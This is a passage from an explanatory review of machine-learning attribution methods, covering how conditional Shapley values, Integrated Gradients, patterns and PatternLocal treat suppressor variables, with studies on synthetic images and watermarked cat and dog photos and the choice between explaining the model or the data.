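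Conditional Shapley values take the relationships between inputs into account. Suppose s and d are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Given only that x1 is 3, the expected output is 1.5, because half of the variance in x1 comes from the signal. Given only x2, the expected output is 0, and given both inputs, it is 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives 1.25 to x1 and −0.25 to x2. The suppressor's attribution is much smaller in magnitude than before, but usually not zero.

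However, conditional values also give nonzero attributions to inputs that the model ignores, as Sundararajan and Najmi found in their diabetes model. The table also includes an input x3 that equals the signal but has no effect on the model's output.

| Explanation at x1 = 3, x2 = 2, x3 = 1 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values | 3 | −2 | 0 |
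| Conditional Shapley values | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern has the same weakness as the conditional values, and gives x3 as much credit as x1. A user cannot determine from either one which inputs the model would respond to.

#### A causal correction

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, examine Shapley values for the expected target instead of a model's output. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is typical of a diabetic who ate no carbohydrate, but also of a healthy person who ate 100 grams. For a given reading, eating more carbohydrate is therefore evidence against diabetes, and carbohydrate gets negative Shapley values when intake is high. Someone could easily misread these negative values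 as a health benefit of carbohydrate.

Their correction treats the other features as if someone had set their values by hand, rather than as observations. A glucose reading set to 125 by hand would contain no information about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrate gets a value of zero. The calculation needs a diagram of which variables cause which others, and data alone generally can't provide one.

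A simpler option is to relate each feature to the target separately, but this can miss interactions. For example, suppose two independent variables are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Neither variable alone helps predict the target, but the two together determine it. Martin and Haufe instead use the product of the two variables as the target, which doesn't illustrate the point because learning that one variable is 1 raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.5.

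### Tests with known answers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built artificial images knowing which pixels were related to the class. For each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal was in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a disturbance was in the upper-left and upper-right corners. Correlated noise covered the whole image. The upper-right pixels could therefore help a classifier only as suppressors.

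They trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest signal strength, and explained them with more than a dozen methods. They scored each method by its AUC for separating class-related pixels from the rest.

| Methods | Score at medium and high signal strength |
|---|---|
| Patterns, two extensions to neural networks (PatternNet and PatternAttribution), and FIRM, which also uses correlations between inputs | Highest, nearly perfect at the highest strength |
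| SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values | About 0.6 |

The coefficients, SHAP, LIME and most of the other methods gave substantial importance to the upper-right corner. The shuffling methods and layer-wise relevance propagation scored it well above the lower-left corner, which contained signal without the disturbance. The study did not include Integrated Gradients, and it used SHAP in a mode that allows for correlated inputs.

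The scoring favours patterns because it counts a pixel as important if the pixel is statistically related to the class, and in these data the covariance that defines a pattern is enough to detect that relationship. The low scores for LIME and SHAP therefore show that users can't assume a highlighted pixel is related to the class, not that either method described the classifier incorrectly. PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, so they revealed little about that image.

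#### Nonlinear classifiers

Gjølbye and colleagues extended patterns to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear explanation of one prediction, such as LIME's, then uses nearby training records to regress the inputs on that explanation's output.

In one example from Gjølbye and colleagues, the inputs are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. Here x3 is a suppressor. The function (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3) equals s1·s2, so its sign gives the class, but its slope for x3 is s1 − s2, which is rarely zero. Gjølbye and colleagues state that PatternLocal gives x3 a score of exactly zero for any neighbourhood that weights all directions equally. But their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when nearby records get more weight. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs are almost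 uncorrelated, so the pattern becomes proportional to the slopes and x3 gets a nonzero score again. A more local explanation can therefore be worse at removing suppressors.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on artificial 64-by-64-pixel images with shapes hidden in noise. As *EXACT* (2024) explains, smoothing the noise creates suppressors, because a background pixel then shares noise with nearby pixels in the shape. PatternLocal was more accurate than Integrated Gradients, LIME and the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. But for moving shapes in smoothed noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, even though they don't use the classifier. The researchers tuned every explanation method's settings using the correct answers, which are not available for real data.

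#### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions show what a network has learned. They trained convolutional networks on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did.

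Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar test images to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Yet Integrated Gradients and four other methods highlighted the watermark whichever version the network was trained on. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance these methods assigned to that area, while the training version explained at most 3 per cent.

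Some of this importance may be genuine, because networks trained without watermarks can still react to them. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had watermarks. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark made "dog" more or less likely. Even so, a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a network uses it to tell the classes apart.

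The watermark also received much less importance when smaller numbers represented brighter pixels. This is unsurprising for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, because the method multiplies the average slope by the pixel's value.

### True to the model or true to the data

It would be odd to call a suppressor unimportant to the model, because without x2, the best linear prediction from x1 explains only half of the variance in the target. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that an explanation can be meant to describe either the model or the data, and that the right choice depends on the application. They contrast credit risk with biological discovery.

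A bank explaining why it refused a loan has to describe its model. If the model computes x1 − x2, a lower x2 would raise the applicant's score even if x2 had nothing to do with repayment. Coefficients, Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values all suit this purpose, although they describe different changes. Developers who want to remove unused inputs and anyone checking the model's behaviour on altered records also need an explanation of the model.

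Scientists looking for genes or brain regions related to a disease need an explanation of the data. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reviews about 409 studies that applied explanation methods to brain data, and describes finding scientific or clinical insights as a crucial need in healthcare. But Gjølbye and colleagues point out that a model that detects epilepsy might use a sensor over an unaffected region to cancel noise. Common methods could then highlight that region as well as the affected one. This is a reason to be cautious about Thomas and colleagues' advice to use the gradient to study the brain.

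Access to the model can also determine the choice. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from data and predictions without running the model on new inputs, so it can aim only to be true to the data.

Some questions require both kinds of explanation. Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model with a nonzero coefficient for a protected attribute such as sex may be using sex to predict performance, or may be removing the effect of sex from another input. The coefficient alone doesn't show which. Choosing a medical treatment requires more than both explanations, because even a feature that is related to a disease may be a symptom, and treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

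For a linear model, reporting each input's covariance with the output alongside its coefficient takes little extra work. An input with a large coefficient but a covariance near zero may be a suppressor.
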